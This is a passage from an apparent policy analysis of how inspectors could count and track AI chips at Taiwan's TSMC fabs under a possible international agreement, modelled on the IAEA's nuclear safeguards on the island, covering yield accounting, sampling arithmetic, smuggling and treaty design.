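The parties behind the 2026 referendum cited electricity supply, prices and the needs of energy-intensive industries such as chipmaking as reasons for nuclear power. Their public arguments are weak evidence about secret intentions, since there was no public campaign for a bomb in the 1970s either. But Taiwan was an authoritarian state then, and politicians can now raise the subject openly. In October 2004, a day before the report about plutonium traces, an opposition legislator asked Premier Yu Shyi-kun whether a five-person team was planning to develop nuclear weapons.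 Yu denied that Taiwan was developing them.

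## Counting AI chips at the factory

Nuclear inspectors in Taiwan work at five sites, where they count fuel assemblies and look for traces of old experiments. AI chip inspectors would work mainly at the plants of one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), counting a legal product that leaves the island every day.

As of December 2026, no international agreement provides for counting AI chips at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or ways of verifying them, none of which governments have adopted. The closest measure in force is US export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips but do not limit how many anyone makes.

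An agreement might cap the number of AI chips, ban some kinds, or allow only approved buyers. Inspectors would need to know how many chips the factories make, what kind they are and who receives them. They could count the chips on the production line and identify the kind from the design. They would find it harder to learn at the factory who receives the chips, because TSMC makes them for design companies such as Nvidia, which then sell them to others.

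The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from the fab to a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, cite the IAEA's inspections in Taiwan as a precedent for including the island in the treaty.

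### From the design file to the loading dock

A chip starts as a design file. Mask makers turn it into masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and a lithography machine projects the patterns onto a silicon wafer. An inspector could count the designs and sets of masks, and later check that the chips match the registered design. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing that check at fabs, since altered hardware might evade the controls an agreement relies on.

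A company could register an AI processor as something else. Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside, but say that today's AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. These claims are consistent if the inspector sees the design or the finished product rather than only the bare silicon.

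Chip size is another clue to whether a wafer holds AI processors, and an inspector could see it without learning any secrets. A wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, called dies, which the factory later cuts apart. A large AI die measures about 800 square millimetres and a phone processor about 100, so a wafer holds roughly 60 large AI dies or 600 phone processors. But designers can also build one AI processor from several small dies, so size would not identify every AI processor.

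Inspectors would next count wafer starts, the blank wafers that enter production. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced fab. A company might report fewer wafers than it processes, or record AI wafers as another product. Hiding AI wafers this second way is easier where one fab makes both kinds of wafer. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple dominate the same advanced capacity at TSMC.

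*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists checks that closely parallel nuclear inspections. Inspectors could fit instruments to the factory's machines or their power supply, compare purchases of materials with declared output, and survey the building for secret rooms and undeclared machines. A company could falsify one of these records fairly easily, but would struggle to make them all agree.

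Nobody knows how many dies on a wafer work until probes test each one after fabrication. The share that work, called the yield, depends on the design and on how long the fab has been running the process, and companies guard it closely. A company might be tempted to understate the yield, because a working die recorded as faulty drops out of the count. It could also sell a fast chip under the name of a slower model to evade a performance limit. Inspectors could retest a sample of rejected dies and watch the company destroy the rest. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests taking samples midway through production to check that chips contain whatever features an agreement requires.

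AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. If each processor uses eight stacks, a packaging plant that has used eight million stacks should have made about a million processors. The stack count is useful because it comes from other companies, largely outside Taiwan, much as the joint notification of nuclear exports brings in a second government. The count would miss processors designed for ordinary memory, and a buyer could claim that some stacks were faulty or still in storage.

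Advanced packaging joins these parts into a finished AI chip. TSMC's main process, CoWoS, mounts the processor dies and memory on a shared layer. This is probably the best place to count, because the product is now recognisable as an AI chip and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, no other company offers such packaging at a comparable scale. Packaging may not stay so concentrated. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), Nvidia and the large cloud companies are turning to Amkor and UMC because TSMC cannot meet demand. Some wafers from TSMC's fabs in Arizona also travel to Taiwan for packaging, so inspectors would have to follow them across a border. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes holding the most recent holder responsible for any wafer or die that goes missing on the way.

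Finally, the chips leave for the companies that build servers. Inspectors could read the serial numbers and compare them with the list of buyers. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch factory gates and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile. Gate checks are less effective for chips, since a van could carry thousands. Inspectors at the gate also could not tell whether the named buyer is the real one.

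### One month of production

TSMC could have the capacity to package about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI. That estimate is rough because AsiaAI.FYI is a newsletter relaying a Taiwanese technology site. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports packaging yields above 98%. TSMC does not publish the other figures for particular processors, so this example assumes that each packaging wafer holds 15 AI chips, each chip contains two 800-square-millimetre processor dies, and 60% of those dies work.

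chips finished = 130,000 wafers × 15 chips × 98% ≈ 1.9 million

This is probably an upper limit. Some of the capacity goes to other products, and a year at this rate would yield more than the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

The processor dies come from different wafers, 300 millimetres across. Dividing a wafer's area by the area of a die gives 88, but the dies at the round edge are incomplete. A standard approximation subtracts them:

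dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150² ÷ 800) − (π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 800)) ≈ 88 − 24 = 64

Packaging starts with 1.95 million chips, of which 2% fail. The fabs must therefore process:

processor wafers = (1.95 million × 2 dies) ÷ (64 dies × 60%) ≈ 102,000

*TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (TechNode, 2026) gives about the same figure for the planned capacity of TSMC's newest process alone.

An inspector could use these numbers like the material balance in nuclear safeguards, comparing the wafers that went in with the chips that came out. The comparison is weakest on yield, the share of dies that work. If 61% of the dies worked and the company reported 60%, about 65,000 good dies a month would be missing from the records, enough for 33,000 chips. Packaging failures account for another 39,000 chips, and someone would have to confirm that those were broken.

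A fab can identify each die by its wafer and its position on that wafer, so inspectors could require the company to account for every reject instead of relying on averages. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has such a rule for finished chips, which count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Applying the rule to dies would mean storing or destroying about 2.6 million rejects a month in this example.

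The work would also grow quickly. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of a large increase next year, and AsiaAI.FYI gives a target of 260,000 packaging wafers a month by 2028, twice the current estimate.

### How many missing chips would matter

The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a state needs for a first bomb. Nobody has set an equivalent for chips. One way to set it is to estimate how many chips it would take to train a large AI model in secret.

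Researchers measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Shavit projected that a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, would take about 10²⁶. Under the assumptions that Scher and colleagues make, an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. For a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

H100s needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 8.64 million) ≈ 11,600

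If a current chip is equivalent to four H100s, the run needs about 2,900 chips, which is 0.15% of the month's output above, or just over an hour of production. With an error of one percentage point in the yield, ten times that many chips could go unnoticed.

The draft treaty sets a much stricter limit. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the draft's threshold for monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, its threshold for a ban. Under the assumption above, 16 H100s have as much computing power as four current chips, far too few to detect with any estimate based on average yields.

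How strict the factory count must be depends on what other inspectors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. If so, the factory count matters most for smaller groups of chips, though an organisation could split a large training run among small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state could train a model on 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, and would accept the extra cost if it wanted to hide the work.

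The threshold would also shrink over time, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, so a number written into a treaty would soon be out of date. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, the threshold would fall from 2,900 chips to about 320 in two years, even if the chips did not improve.

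Inspectors would at least have more time than with stolen plutonium metal, which a prepared state could turn into weapon parts in seven to ten days. In the example, training alone takes more than three months.

### Random checks on the records

Nobody could trace nearly two million chips a month by hand, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose 1% of the records are false. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true one, so:

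chance of finding at least one false record in n checks = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 300 checks. This number is nearly the same for a list of 100,000 chips or ten million. It rises steeply when fewer records are false, as the table shows for a month's output of 1.9 million chips. Each row gives the number of current chips that could complete a training run in 100 days, and the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them missing.

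| Training run (FLOP) | Chips missing | Share of a month's output | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 29,000 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 10²⁶ | 2,900 | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 | 0.015% | 20,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 29 | 0.0015% | 190,000 |

A few hundred checks a month would therefore be enough to protect against theft on the scale of the largest runs, but not to enforce the draft treaty's ban. Spreading the theft over a year instead of a month would also make each month's sample less likely to reveal it.

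The arithmetic assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If half of the false records pass inspection, inspectors need about 600 checks instead of 300. Sampling from a list also cannot find chips that were never listed. To find those chips, inspectors need the counts of wafers, dies and memory, or they can start from chips they find in a building and look for them in the records.

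Chips are cheapest to check before they leave the factory. Baker suggests making data centres and storage sites keep chips for a minimum period, so that operators can't always claim that the ones an inspector wants to see have just been shipped. The same rule would be expensive at a factory, because one day's output in the example is about 63,000 chips, worth some $2 billion even at the 2025 price of an H100.

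Shavit would also use the factory's list for later inspections. Under his plan, a directory would record who owns each chip, and inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips and read logs of what each had computed. The chips would have to keep tamper-resistant logs. His figures are for a world with ten million chips, and there are now about twice that number. Inspectors would need to check about 6,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. He thought an organisation about the size of the IAEA could monitor runs of 10²⁵ operations or more.

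### What the proposals would ask of fabs

Almost all the proposals rely on there being few factories. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen plants could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023, and Scher and Thiergart write that fewer than 20 make cutting-edge AI chips. The proposals differ more on how far inside those plants inspectors should go.

The least intrusive option is a register of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes collecting production volumes, technical specifications and sales records from chipmakers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register that follows chips from fabrication to destruction, compares it to nuclear material accountancy, and judges it feasible in the near term. A register would be fairly easy to start, since companies already keep most of this information. But without factory visits, it would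 be only as accurate as the companies' reports.

Other proposals include inspections inside chip factories. Baker's is the most specific, though he offers it only to show that methods from nuclear inspection could work, not as a recommendation. Wasil and colleagues consider both occasional visits and continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart would add joint reviews of chip designs, because a government might have a hidden weakness built into the chips meant to monitor it. Koopmanschap and Barten found that six of the eight proposals they reviewed include some tracking of production, but only three include inspections of fabs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) is one that leaves out fab inspections, concentrating on data centres and on finding hidden collections of chips.

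The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. It would stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, and its governing council could cap the world's yearly output. But the draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the methods of monitoring to an unwritten annex. Those are the hardest parts, since they determine which wafers inspectors count and how much of the fab they see.

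Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking works at this stage however low the threshold is, because inspectors follow each chip individually. This is true for finished chips with serial numbers, but it is true for dies only if inspectors can see the record of every die and check the rejects. Such access raises commercial and legal objections that Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze.

TSMC would have good reasons to object to inspections. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector walking through a data centre would learn little that is sensitive, because the layout and the hardware are what the inspector came to see. But a fab's yields and machine settings are trade secrets, and TSMC also holds the designs of customers who compete with one another. Inspectors would need some of this information to do their work, so an agreement would have to limit what they could record and whom they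 could tell.

### Chips compared with plutonium

Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines which of the Agency's methods could apply to AI. Chips are harder to produce in secret than nuclear material. INER could build a separation plant on its own site without inspectors finding it, but nobody can yet make frontier AI chips in a secret fab, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Such a fab is too large and complex to hide, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced fabs use. Inspectors could monitor ASML's sales as well as the fabs. Counting Taiwan's output would still not give the world total, because China has its own growing supply chain.

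Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in solution or powder, which has to be measured, with some error each time. A finished chip is a single object that can carry a permanent number, like a fuel assembly in a storage pond.

Once sold, AI chips are harder to monitor than plutonium. Few organisations have a lawful use for separated plutonium, so finding it in an unexpected place is alarming. AI chips are commercial goods, and the same chip can run a translation service or help train a forbidden model. They also leave no equivalent of the plutonium particles that inspectors can wipe from a wall decades later. Electricity use is a weak substitute for that kind of evidence. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they could be hidden among the world's roughly 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts.

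A missing AI chip loses value as newer ones appear, though better algorithms partly make up for its age. Companies typically replace AI chips after a few years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under full-scope safeguards. He counts four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared sites. In Iraq it had special powers from the UN Security Council, and in Iran, North Korea and Syria it investigated mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. The CIA's informant likewise helped to expose INER's separation plant. By analogy, inspectors at TSMC could probably deter large thefts from the production line, but they would learn little there about chips that had been sold honestly and then resold.

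### Following chips after the sale

Chips have been going missing through resale. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had never before acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

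Senators from both parties questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In his written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and said that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The hearing did not establish how many chips were involved, which is one of the open questions behind McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

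Huang was talking about complete computers. The chips in them had already passed through the fab, the packaging plant and a server factory, so even a perfect count at TSMC would have shown nothing wrong.

Even without smuggling, the ownership of some chips is unclear. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to particular companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, but the group is more than a thousand times as large as the 2,900 chips in the example.

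Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain why chips are hard to trace. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Under American rules, Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for what a reseller does only if they know it intends to divert the chips, although they may not ignore warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on shipping documents low in effectiveness, because people can forge papers and hide behind other companies, and visits to data centres as highly effective but costly.

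Visits can also fail if inspectors are shown fakes. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced servers that had already gone with replicas that did not work but had copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The IAEA has long worried that dummy fuel assemblies could be used in the same way. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines run and to look for signs of tampering on the labels.

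A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = 300,000 kilometres per second × delay ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Avellar and Grunewald add that the method reveals little about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse and have not yet been switched on. For that period, they propose checking carrier tracking data and warehouse records against the export licence, and they think language models could do much of the reviewing.

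Inspectors at a data centre also need to know which chips should be there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US export records show what companies have shipped over time, but not what each site holds now. A register could fill this gap if it began at the packaging plant and each new owner had to update it. It would be useful even if the factory count were off by several thousand chips, because most smuggled chips would have been on the register when they left Taiwan.

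## Drafting a comparable arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories

If a chip register begins at the packaging plant, inspectors need the right to enter the plant, and no international body has that right. Scher and colleagues appear to be the only ones who cite the IAEA's work in Taiwan as a precedent, and nobody seems to have tried rewriting the nuclear clauses for chips. Anyone who did would first have to settle who would sign the agreement.

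### Who would sign

Taiwan's exclusion from weapons treaties, which the Carnegie Endowment (2012) called paradoxical, has done limited harm because Taiwan follows their rules voluntarily. Exclusion from a chip treaty could do far more harm. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It, would allow sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to members but "not to non-Party States or other entities". Read literally, this would stop the Dutch company ASML from selling lithography machines to TSMC unless Taiwan could join. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that the body keeping its chip register be modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, two export control groups that exclude Taiwan.

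Having AIT and TECRO sign is a tested way around this problem. They signed the nuclear agreement of 2013 and, on 12 February 2026, a broad trade agreement. Their *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* refers to Taiwan's government as "the authorities of the territory represented by TECRO" and names the office on each side that will carry it out. Adding an international agency as a third signatory is untested. The IAEA signed with the Republic of China in 1971, and for the later inspection powers it only exchanged letters with Taiwan's nuclear regulator. A new agency could avoid this difficulty if its charter allowed it to sign agreements with bodies such as TECRO.

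The agency could instead contract with the companies. TSMC can sign a contract with anyone, and nobody would have to discuss Taiwan's status. The closest nuclear precedent is the private inspection company that West Germany planned in 1981 and never used. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and courts usually award money for a breach, which would not show where the chips went. The Diplomat's *The Case for a Taiwan-US Semiconductor Agreement* (2025) makes the related complaint that Taiwan-US cooperation on chips already relies too much on one firm. Contracts would be more useful for settling details. The trilateral agreement leaves these to "subsidiary arrangements", and a contract with TSMC could likewise specify which doors inspectors use and what they may copy.

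Taiwan could also join under a name that does not imply statehood. The trade agreement uses Taiwan's name in the World Trade Organization (WTO), "the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The WTO admits customs territories that run their own trade policy, and China is also a member. A chip treaty with the same rule could give Taiwan a full seat. That would be fairer to Taiwan, which has the most to inspect, but it would be much harder to get Beijing to accept. Beijing has kept Taiwan out of the World Health Organization's annual assembly since 2017. Taiwan already has a looser tie of this kind to Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. It has not signed the declaration, but it endorsed the principles in a joint statement with Washington, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

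An agreement between the agency, AIT and TECRO, with company contracts under it, looks the most workable. It would bind the authorities without requiring other governments to vote on Taiwan's status.

### What would oblige the factories to take part

Taiwan accepted nuclear inspections partly because it needed American reactors and fuel. TSMC also depends on foreign suppliers. It relies on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines and on Japanese companies for other equipment and many of the chemicals. American companies dominate several kinds of machine and the software for designing chips. All three governments control these exports. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its controls in July 2023, and the Netherlands extended its licensing that September.

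These controls determine where equipment may go, but they do not require a lawful buyer to open its production lines to inspectors. Nuclear suppliers do require their customers to accept inspections, and the three governments would have to add a similar condition to their licences. If only one of them did, TSMC might still feel pressure to accept, but a company elsewhere could look for substitutes for that country's equipment.

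The United States has the longest legal reach. Its foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* (2025) quotes an expert who described American technology as "contaminating" whatever it goes into. The rule resembles the clause in the 2013 nuclear agreement that treats everything nuclear in Taiwan "as though" it were American, except that Taiwan signed that agreement and the United States wrote the product rule alone.

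The 2026 trade agreement would change that. Article 5.2 commits Taiwan to align its export controls with the American rule, prevent the diversion of advanced chips to countries including China, and prosecute smugglers. Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, argues in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal* (2026) that this turns one company's compliance into a duty that both governments share. When Lin wrote, Taiwan's legislature had not yet approved the agreement. Article 5.2 does not provide for counting chips at a factory, but officials could add inspection to its list of duties more easily than they could start a new list.

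A fab has no single input like reactor fuel that suppliers could withhold. Its operator already owns the machines but needs spare parts, visiting engineers, software licences and new machines for each generation of chips. Withholding these would probably reduce output gradually and stop expansion. It would also hurt the suppliers, since TSMC is one of ASML's largest customers and makes the chips that Nvidia and Apple sell. Suppliers could therefore more believably threaten to delay new machines than to shut down existing ones.

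That leaves a weakness that Scher and Thiergart see in shared export controls generally, which is that they are hard to enforce if a country later decides to break the agreement. The draft on If Anyone Builds It restricts chipmaking machines more tightly than chips because a country could join, build up a supply chain and then leave, though Taiwan already has one.

### What to put on the list

A list of named fabs would be quick to write and easy to inspect, but it would repeat the mistake that let INER build a separation plant outside the inspectors' reach. TSMC could open a new fab or send wafers to an unlisted packaging company. The arrangement could instead cover all production of AI chips in Taiwan, as the nuclear arrangement eventually covered everything nuclear. An AI chip is harder to define than uranium, so the agency would need authority to revise the definition every year or so.

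The nuclear inventory offers a way to combine the two. A building is on it automatically for as long as it holds listed material. Under the same rule for chips, a packaging plant or warehouse would come under inspection when a listed wafer arrived and could leave the list when the last listed chip had gone. A die could count as listed from when its wafer enters production, as plutonium does from when it forms, so nobody could argue that unfinished dies were outside the agreement.

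Joint notification would also work well for chip factories. The supplying government and Taiwan would each report a new lithography machine when it arrived. These machines are enormous and ASML keeps track of them, so a secret fab would need both an unreported machine and a supplier willing to hide the sale.

A list confined to Taiwan would give companies a reason to make AI chips elsewhere. Fabs in Arizona, Japan, South Korea and China would have to accept the same checks, though most could do so through ordinary agreements between states.

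### If the agency stopped inspecting

The nuclear model's fallback inspections would also suit chips, but the replacement inspectors would have to arrive much faster. Used fuel stays in its pond, so American inspectors could recount it after a gap of several weeks. At the rate in the earlier example, TSMC would finish about 63,000 AI chips a day, and nobody could recount them once they had left the island. The agency's cameras and counters would have to keep running during any gap, and the replacement inspectors would need training and passes in advance.

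The notice period matters for the same reason. Both the trilateral agreement and the trade agreement set it at six months, which is long enough for an advanced fab to make two complete batches of chips for a stockpile. A one-year period, as in the 2013 nuclear agreement, would not prevent stockpiling either, but inspectors would keep counting throughout and other governments would have longer to respond.

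### Six clauses and their nuclear models

The clauses in the table are inferred from the nuclear texts, and no government or researcher has published them as a proposal. Section numbers refer to the trilateral agreement of 1971. Article numbers and mentions of the Agreed Minute refer to the 2013 agreement in the White House papers.

| Clause | Version for chips | Nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The agency, AIT and TECRO sign. Companies sign access contracts under the agreement. | The three signatures of 1971; AIT and TECRO in 2013; section 22 on subsidiary arrangements |
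| Promise | Taiwan keeps listed plants and chips within internationally agreed limits, and the agency checks. | Sections 2 and 4, on military use |
| List | Every plant able to make AI chips, whoever supplied its machines, and any building while it holds listed wafers or chips. | Sections 10 and 12; Agreed Minute, section 1 |
| Notification | Taiwan and the supplying government jointly report each lithography machine within two weeks of arrival. | Sections 9 and 11 |
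| Supply | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan make inspection a condition of their licences, and undertake to supply reliably in return. | Articles 4.5, 10.1 and 11 |
| Fallback | Inspectors from several named governments take over at once if the agency stops. Duties continue for chips already listed. | Sections 6, 7 and 33; Articles 10.4 and 15.4 |

The promise is the clause that depends most on other agreements. The 1971 wording, "no military purpose", could be understood on its own, but a promise to keep chips "within agreed limits" has no definite meaning until governments agree on those limits, whether on total output, on buyers or on what the chips may compute.

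The supply clause, Article 4.5 of the nuclear agreement, also binds the American side, which must "endeavor" to take the steps needed for a reliable and timely supply of fuel. TSMC would want at least as strong a commitment for its machines and software, since inspection would otherwise burden it without any benefit.

Two of the less prominent nuclear rules would be useful in a fab. The first is that the IAEA's plutonium figure applies during a dispute. A similar rule for chip yields would prevent TSMC from leaving chips out of its accounts by prolonging an argument. The second, in the trilateral agreement, sends unresolved disputes to binding arbitration and lets the president of the International Court of Justice appoint an arbitrator if a party fails to name its own. The 2013 agreement provides only for negotiation, which would probably be too slow for a product that loses value every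 month.

### A guarantor with its own chip industry

In the nuclear arrangement, the United States wanted the rule kept because, like China, it did not want Taiwan to have a bomb. But American companies are the largest buyers of the chips that inspectors would count. If an agreement limited AI training everywhere, the most likely reason to under-report Taiwan's output would be to supply an American laboratory. Fallback inspection by the United States alone would therefore leave the count to the government of the buyers with the most to gain from under-reporting.

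Taiwan has a different reason for concern, because Washington wants more of the industry for itself. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable. AI can make it unstoppable* described a reported plan for the US government to invest in Intel as a sign that it did not want to rely on TSMC alone. Washington took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. Chang (2026) reported for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that in November 2026 the US Trade Representative listed Taiwan's repeated support for manufacturing, especially high technology, as an unreasonable practice. An American inspector who learned TSMC's yields would be working for a government that owns part of a competitor.

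Copying the 2013 nuclear agreement's ban on unfair commercial advantage would help Taiwan a little but not China, although violations are hard to prove.

Spreading the guarantee across several governments is a better answer to both problems. The Netherlands and Japan would already be involved as suppliers. Neither recognises Taiwan, and the same difficulty left Canada with no way to inspect the reactor it had supplied. But both have offices in Taipei that do the work of embassies, and Japan's, which is a private association, signs agreements with a Taiwanese counterpart. If inspectors came from three or four governments, they would find it harder to conceal a shipment meant for one of those governments. But Japan and the Netherlands are close American partners, so Beijing might see little difference from an American guarantee unless the group included a country such as Singapore or Switzerland.

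The United States could also accept the same inspections at home. The trilateral agreement had an American inventory as well as a Taiwanese one, but the American inventory covered only material that came back from Taiwan, such as plutonium, and what the United States produced with it. For chips, the American inventory would have to include the fabs in Arizona and the data centres that receive TSMC's output. That would be a large concession, but without it China would have good grounds to call the arrangement one-sided.

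A guarantor with a stake in the outcome is still useful for some purposes. Washington has strong reasons to look for chips on their way to China, and Beijing has equally strong reasons to look for chips missing from American declarations. An arrangement that let both governments see the same records would use both motives to detect violations.

### What Beijing might accept

China has made no known statement on inspecting Taiwan's fabs, so any forecast has to rest on its interests and past behaviour. Beijing rejected nuclear inspections in Taiwan when Canada asked for its approval in 1972, but later tolerated them while it sat on the IAEA's Board. It would probably object to the form of a chip agreement too, because any text that TECRO signs with an international agency would suggest that Taiwan can make agreements for itself. The 1971 signatures could at least be excused because they came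 before the Board's decision on China's seat, but a new agreement would not have that excuse.

The drafters could reduce the offence to Beijing by using Taiwan's WTO name and having the agency disclaim any view on Taiwan's status, as the IAEA does in its footnotes. They could also tell Beijing about the plan early without asking for its approval. When China was asked in 1972, it refused, and it then had to maintain that refusal, at least in words.

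Whether Beijing would want the factories checked depends on what the checks are for. If the agreement limited everyone's AI chips, China would gain a great deal from an accurate count, because most of the chips go to its main rival. If the count mainly served American export controls, China would be helping to enforce an embargo against itself. Beijing could easily see it that way, since the 2026 trade agreement commits Taiwan to keeping advanced chips out of China. Relations between Washington and Beijing are also uncertain. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the United States proposes to raise its new duty on Chinese goods from 20% to 40%, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026).

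Beijing might ask to send its own inspectors. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse, for security and commercial reasons, because a Chinese engineer in a TSMC fab could learn things that Chinese chipmakers have spent years trying to work out. Under the nuclear agreement, TECRO may not unreasonably refuse fallback inspectors. Applying that rule to Chinese nationals would immediately cause a dispute.

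China could take part without entering the factories. It could choose at random which dies and chips the inspectors check, and receive the results with trade secrets removed. If Beijing picks 2,000 serial numbers from a month's output after TSMC has submitted its records, the company cannot know in advance which false entries to correct. Inspectors from a third country would do the checking, and a laboratory that both sides trusted could examine some of the chips. Beijing would still have to trust the third country, but it would have to take much less on trust than if the United States chose the sample, did the checking and announced the result. China could gain a larger role by opening its own fabs on equal terms.

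The trade agreement may complicate this. Article 5.2 bars Taiwan from arranging scientific and technical cooperation with the authorities of "countries of concern", and specifically mentions AI. A hostile lawyer could argue that inspection is cooperation of this kind, though that is not obvious. Other articles let the United States end the trade agreement if Taiwan signs a digital trade or preferential economic agreement with China. Lin reads these articles as aimed at direct deals between Taiwan and China, not at wider bodies to which both belong. Taiwan would therefore be safer dealing only with the agency.

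### Starting without an agency

The 1971 trilateral agreement could be short because it applied existing IAEA rules by naming the documents that contained them. These were the rules for inspectors, adopted in 1961, and the general safeguards rules, adopted between 1965 and 1968. The agreement also took over an existing inventory. There is no comparable agency, rulebook or inventory for chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a technical body to send inspectors, but that body has not been set up.

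This is the most serious practical objection, because Taiwan's arrangement preserved an existing inspection system. If no agency had been carrying out inspections on the island in 1971, it is hard to see who would have started them after the United Nations vote.

Chip inspection could start under a bilateral agreement and pass to an international agency later, as nuclear inspection in Taiwan did. The United States had inspection rights there from 1955, the year before governments agreed on the IAEA's founding statute, and handed the work over to the IAEA only in 1964. AIT and TECRO could agree on counting and reporting now, and write into the text that an international agency will take over when one exists.

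The trade agreement reaffirms rules on confidential information and "compliance visits" that the two sides had already accepted for customs purposes. A customs visit is very different from an inspection of a fab, but with these rules in place, officials would not have to invent every procedure.

Starting with the United States alone would worsen the problem of the interested guarantor, and China might reject anything that grew out of it. Nine years is also a long time in AI. To reduce these problems, the first agreement could set a date for the transfer and require early records to be sealed in a form that a later agency could check.

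Funding need not be an obstacle. Under the trilateral agreement, each party pays for its own duties. A $10 fee on every AI chip in the earlier example would raise about $230 million a year and add about 0.03% to the price of a chip that costs as much as an H100 did in 2025.

### Who needs whom

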